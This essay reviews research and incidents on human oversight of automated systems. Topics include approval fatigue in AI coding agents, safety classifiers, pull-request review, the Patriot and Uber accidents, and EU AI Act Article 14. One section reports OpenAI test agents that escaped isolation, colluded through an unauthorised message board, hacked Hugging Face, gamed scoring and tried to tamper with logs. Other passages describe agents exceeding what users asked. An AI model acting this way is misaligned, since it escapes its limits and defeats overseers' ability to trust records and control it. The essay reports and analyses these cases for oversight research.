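The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A programmer who reads the explanations lacks this protection, which is a disadvantage if AI can out-argue champion debaters.

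### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* came out in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1 per cent of turns nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

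Users who give an agent more freedom may also interrupt it more. A programmer who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent proceed without asking, she has to interrupt it to correct it before it finishes. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and haven't necessarily stopped supervising it.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that they supervise as closely as before. The study counts interruptions per turn, and experienced users' turns may contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later found that a typical prompt led to about 5 actions in novices' sessions and about 12 in experts'. If new users had 5 actions per turn and experienced users had 12, interruptions would fall from 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 133, despite occurring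 in a larger share of turns. This only shows what is possible, because a novice at a task isn't the same as a new user of Claude Code. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works better against slow mistakes than fast ones. A programmer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but she has little chance of stopping a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

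The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. This looks like the behaviour of the robot in an assistance game, which asks when the answer is worth more than the delay. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. The off-switch game also suggests a limit to this safeguard, because an agent that is confident in a wrong goal has little reason to ask.

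Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, human involvement falls as tasks get harder. A person seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. About 8,000 of the nearly one million actions sampled, or 0.8 per cent, seemed irreversible.

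### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. A better test is to plant a request that the reviewer should refuse.

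Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this fall, but people who click through requests quickly may also have reached the 50th request more often.

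The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

We can use the off-switch game to estimate roughly what such a check is worth. In the earlier example of an action worth either +10 or −12, stopping every bad action would save 4.8 on average. A reviewer who never blocks a good action and stops 13.6 per cent of the bad ones would therefore add about 0.65 on average (0.136 × 4.8).

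| Who checks | Bad actions stopped | Value added, out of 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.24 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.65 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 0.82 |
| Classifier | 89% | 4.27 |

This example is only an illustration, since 40 per cent of its actions are bad, while nearly all real requests are probably harmless. It does show that when a reviewer is poor, small losses elsewhere can cancel the benefit of asking her. If the delay lowered the payoff by more than 0.65, the robot would do better to act at once. If she also refused 11 per cent of the good actions, her check would bring no benefit even without any delay.

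Programmers' own accounts also suggest that attention fades. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

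This is also a problem for systems that learn from approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Refusals can be ambiguous too. A programmer who stops the agent from opening a file of passwords may object only to opening that file, or to any approach that needs a password.

### Making people better reviewers

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones.

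Several factors probably explain the difference. These people saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. But the bad actions were milder and perhaps harder to recognise as bad. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 approved letting the assistant read recent bank transactions.

Asking less often might also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used a model of a reviewer who tires to show that a system can become less safe by asking her about more actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, and its reviewer catches 17 per cent of the dangerous ones in her first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. If the agent asks about all 200, and the dangerous actions are evenly spread, she catches 8 per cent of them. If it asks only about the 50 that look riskiest, and these include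 three-quarters of the dangerous ones, she catches about 13 per cent. The benefit depends on how well the agent identifies risky actions, since the reviewer never sees the rest.

Yan also tested two ways of asking users for approval less often, and neither improved protection. In one group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 overreaching ones. People in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions. In another group, 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. In the group that set rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people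 had explicitly approved 133 of them.

Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks. Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one. The session was also too short to show whether fewer requests would keep people alert for a whole working day.

### A classifier in place of a person

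The classifier's 89 per cent figure comes from commands that researchers made clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the command as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. So replacing the human reviewer with a classifier doesn't remove the alignment problem, because the classifier also has to infer what people want from incomplete evidence.

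Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Auto mode would also look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than under manual approval.

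The company has a commercial interest in these results, because customers have more reason to pay for an agent that gets more done. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. But it also published the classifier's 17 per cent miss rate and acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

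On this evidence, the classifier is probably better than a typical user at stopping dangerous commands in ordinary coding. The evidence that it would also do better against a misaligned agent is much weaker. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative, and says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The classifier is also one of Anthropic's own models, so it could share a fault with the agent it checks.

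In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, although the data it presented covered only Claude Code. Most other work is harder to check than code, and a mistake in a legal letter may be impossible to take back once the letter is sent.

### More code than people can review

Even if a programmer approves nothing while her agent works, a colleague may review the result. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. This review comes later than a permission request, but the reviewer sees a finished change instead of a single command.

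He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

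| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the number of pull requests tripled. If both changes are measured from about the same starting point, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. Reviewers didn't do less work during this time. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

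Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so quality did not drop suddenly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that were dropped hadn't been catching much. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

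*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code, whether or not AI had written it. Pull requests involving AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a few people who submit a great deal of AI-written code. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment.

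In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can help reviewers keep up, but it also makes their judgement depend on another AI system's description of the code.

### What expertise adds

People still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier identified the decisions in each session and labelled each by who had made it. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

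The study also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. It counted a session as a verified success when there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 15 per cent for experts and 4 per cent for novices. Knowing the subject of the task seemed to help more than being a professional programmer.

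This fits the earlier finding that people contribute more when they are good at the task, but the method may exaggerate the effect. Both ratings came from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the reverse. A user could therefore look more expert because the session went well for other reasons.

In the study, an expert's prompt set off 12 actions and a novice's set off 5, a difference of 140 per cent. After adjusting for the kind of work and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only about 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert. Experts seem to give the agent more to do between prompts, but much of the raw difference probably comes from the tasks they bring to it.

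### Reviewing plans

Since people mainly decide what to do, it may make sense to ask them about the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared what different approval requests show the user. Plans and edit previews gave the most information. The bare command, which commercial products usually show, gave the least.

Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. An agent can't learn much from a reply that is nearly always "yes". A yes-or-no answer with a 3 per cent chance of "no" carries at most about 0.19 bits of information, while one with a 39 per cent chance carries about 0.96, five times as much. A person's response to a plan is therefore probably much better evidence of what she wants than her approval of another command.

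That doesn't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and Anthropic's test used dangerous commands, not dangerous plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who could add, rewrite or split the steps of an agent's plan before it ran. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so splitting a step that called for two could prevent an error. The paper concludes that the agent needs both a good plan and user involvement in planning to succeed, though users can also spoil a good plan.

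Many programmers combine several kinds of oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52.3 per cent check the result at the end and 50.5 per cent set limits beforehand. Only 30.8 per cent said they review changes step by step. The testers' poor results therefore apply to one form of oversight and may not extend to the others.

A good plan also can't cover everything that happens once the work starts. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand would have had no reason to object to the internal upload, because the agent tried the dangerous step only after that upload failed. A programmer who reviews only the plan still needs a classifier, or strict limits on the agent's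 access, to prevent steps like that.

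## Accidents, incidents and the legal duty of human oversight

Tests that plant a dangerous command can measure how often people refuse it, but nobody gets hurt if they approve it. Accident reports cover cases with real harm. In a few of them, official investigators have worked out what the system was doing, what the person in charge could see, how long they had to act and whether they could have stopped it. Any law that requires human oversight, such as the one the European Union has passed, depends on the answers to the same questions.

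### A minute to identify a missile

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, and with about a minute to decide, they fired.

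The Patriot crew were in the loop and could have prevented the deaths by waiting, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But nearly everything they knew gave them reason to fire. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

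Trusting the system makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, which is fewer than one per 20,000 flights but more than one for every five missiles engaged.

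If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones. Any given alarm would probably have been false, even though the system classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. Hardly anyone could work that out in a minute with a missile apparently on its way, so somebody has to tell the crew beforehand.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. More control would have helped the officers only if they had also had better information and more practice using it. An Army briefing described in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles for the loss of some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air.

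### When everyone agrees

On 2 April, a Patriot battery in central Iraq misidentified an American F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also recorded the aircraft as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. According to the official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot.

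Operators in three places had considered the same object and agreed about it. In the false alarm of 1980, people avoided disaster by checking different warning systems against each other. In this case the second check came from another Patriot battery, which could easily have made the same mistake for the same reason. The summary didn't include what had misled the operators. Extra approvers add little protection if they all depend on the same kind of evidence, and each may check less carefully because the others have agreed.

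### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and its operator was on the loop, meaning that she was supposed to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

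| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
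| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it couldn't determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

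Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for an operator who was waiting for the system to warn her. The car was then roughly 75 feet from Herzberg and needed nearly 70 feet to stop under hard braking, which by a rough calculation from the investigators' figures left about a tenth of a second to react. But an operator watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

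This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also considered such inattention a typical effect of automation. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are very poor at watching for a machine's failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer.

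Uber could have planned for this. It had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

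When Uber resumed testing, it restored the second operator and the Volvo braking system. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds, and the company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. Uber already had a rule against phones, but the new measures let it check whether operators were paying attention.

### The moral crumple zone

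A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, and often the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. After both, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

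Arizona prosecutors charged Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber itself wasn't criminally liable.

The case fits Elish's pattern more closely in who was blamed than in how little control that person had. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. But her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. The company made her its main safeguard in emergencies, had good reason to expect her attention to lapse, and hardly checked whether it did.

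The person closest to an accident isn't always blamed for it. US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules, and its investigators reported no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes. Listing factors seems more useful than looking for a culprit, because replacing the crew would have left all eight in place.

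These cases support the earlier argument that people should be responsible for a system in proportion to their power to change it, which may be small for the person at the controls.

### Agents that nobody was approving

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. No person approved each step, and the models had fewer safeguards than usual. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems.

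OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spend a total of six days investigating on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt adds that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

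OpenAI had much longer to act than the Patriot crew, who had a minute, or the Uber operator, who had a few seconds. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

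OpenAI controlled the computers and could have stopped the test at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. To supervise these agents, people would realistically have needed software to pick out what to look at.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a working safeguard that it wasn't using in the test, much as Uber had turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. OpenAI has since promised better monitoring, including of the agents' written reasoning.

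The intrusion was worse than the older accidents in one respect. The Patriot and the Uber car misidentified what was in front of them, and nothing suggests that either was pursuing the wrong goal. The agents at OpenAI were pursuing a high score and took actions that OpenAI calls misaligned with their assigned tasks. A misaligned system, unlike an incompetent one, may tamper with logs, and then the overseer can't rely on the records she would use to catch it.

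Earlier that summer, in June, agents had also accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, without a person approving each step. Without that approval, protection has to come from limits on what the agent can reach, from automatic monitoring or from someone at the organisation whose system it accesses.

### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a case of the last kind in August 2026. During one of its tests, malicious code reached the maintainer of an open-source project unconnected to the test, who refused it.

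One refusal can't show how often maintainers catch such code, but the way open-source projects work suggests why this check had a better chance than the others. Code from outside contributors stays out unless a maintainer accepts it, whereas the Uber operator had to act within seconds to prevent harm. A maintainer can also read the code itself instead of relying on the contributor's description, and she can usually take as long as she likes.

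A maintainer also loses little by turning down a stranger's code. At worst, she may miss a useful feature. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so holding fire seemed likely to get them killed. A programmer with a deadline has less to lose by refusing her own agent's work, but she still loses something. The maintainer also has no habit of approving the stranger's work, because she didn't ask for it and has no history with whoever sent it.

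These advantages can disappear. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, somebody contributed useful work to a widely used open-source project for about two years, became a trusted maintainer and then inserted a back door. An engineer outside the project found it after noticing that logins had become slightly slow. An AI agent could do the same just as patiently, and to many projects at once. Maintainers who receive far more AI-written code than they can read will probably also develop approval fatigue.

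### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and border control, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to:

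1. understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The F/A-18 case suggests that the most important part of this rule is that people confirm the match separately.

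These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), so nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

Even when it applies, it probably won't cover cases like the ones above. The Act excludes military systems and most research and testing before a product's release, and it leaves cars largely to separate vehicle regulations. Its list is still useful for comparing these cases. The Patriot crew could hold their fire and the Uber operator could take control by touching the brake, so both had the fourth and fifth abilities. They lacked much of what the first three require, and it is much harder for a company to help people know when to stop a system than to give them a stop button. The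 crew's training hadn't prepared them for false alarms and had taught them to trust the system. The operator got no useful output to interpret, and Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. Officials can't reliably judge how good an algorithm's advice is or notice its mistakes, and they often make the result worse when they override it.

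He also thought that these policies do harm, because a government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The algorithm then goes into use with its flaws, and the policy makes the official a moral crumple zone, the person positioned to take the blame.

This criticism applies especially to the second item in Article 14's list, awareness of automation bias, because people who know about the bias may still be unable to resist it. In the trial of doctors with 20 hours of AI training, planted errors still worsened their reasoning. But human overseers can still catch some bad actions. The people who supervised a simulated assistant stopped a far larger share of them than Anthropic's paid testers did. How well people do depends a lot on what they see, how often they have to decide and how rare the bad cases are.

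Under Green's alternative, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed overseers can do what it expects of them. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would move much of the burden from the individual overseer to the institution, as Uber's changes did after the crash. The process would be slow, and some agencies would no doubt present weak evidence as sufficient, but critics could at least challenge that evidence. Regulators could read "effectively" in Article 14 as a similar requirement for evidence, and ask companies to prove that their overseers catch planted errors.

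### Oversight as a way to appeal

Besides catching errors as they happen, human oversight can give people a way to challenge decisions. A person refused a loan or a visa may want somebody to explain the decision, listen to her side and change the result. EU data-protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome in certain fully automated decisions. This case for human oversight is compatible with most of Green's evidence, because an official who misses errors during routine checks may still handle a complaint well.

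There is a good statistical reason to expect that. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, then by the earlier formula a reviewer who checks every decision improves on it only if she overturns wrong decisions at more than 99 times the rate of right ones. But suppose people appeal mainly when they have grounds to, and 20 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong. The ratio then only has to exceed 4. Applicants also bring evidence that the machine didn't have, such as proof that a debt on their record belongs to someone else.

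Appeals can't undo a fatal crash, and they don't help people who don't know that an automated decision was unfair to them. The patients whom the American care algorithm overlooked had little reason to suspect anything. An appeal can also change the result only if the official who hears it has the authority to reverse the decision and enough time to look into it.

### What accident reports leave out

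An accident report nearly always describes an intervention that failed or never came. If operators prevented 99 out of 100 collisions, investigators would study the one that happened, and someone who read only their report might conclude that operators are useless.

Uber's own records, for example, list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars while they were driving themselves before Herzberg's death. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Taking over may have prevented something much worse, but the event was listed only because it ended in a collision. We can therefore use these cases to study how oversight fails, but not to estimate how often it does.

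Nobody can observe what would have happened if events had gone differently. The claim that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado is an inference, and Volvo's results come from a simulation. OpenAI's claim about its guardrails is weaker than both, because the company has an interest in the claim being believed and made it when it already knew what to look for.

The scope of an investigation also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had emerged in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training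 runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Aviation has long had confidential systems for reporting near misses, and companies that run AI agents could record each time a person stops an agent. A car company can replay a human takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. Researchers can run a software agent's refused action in a sealed copy of the system to see what it would have done.
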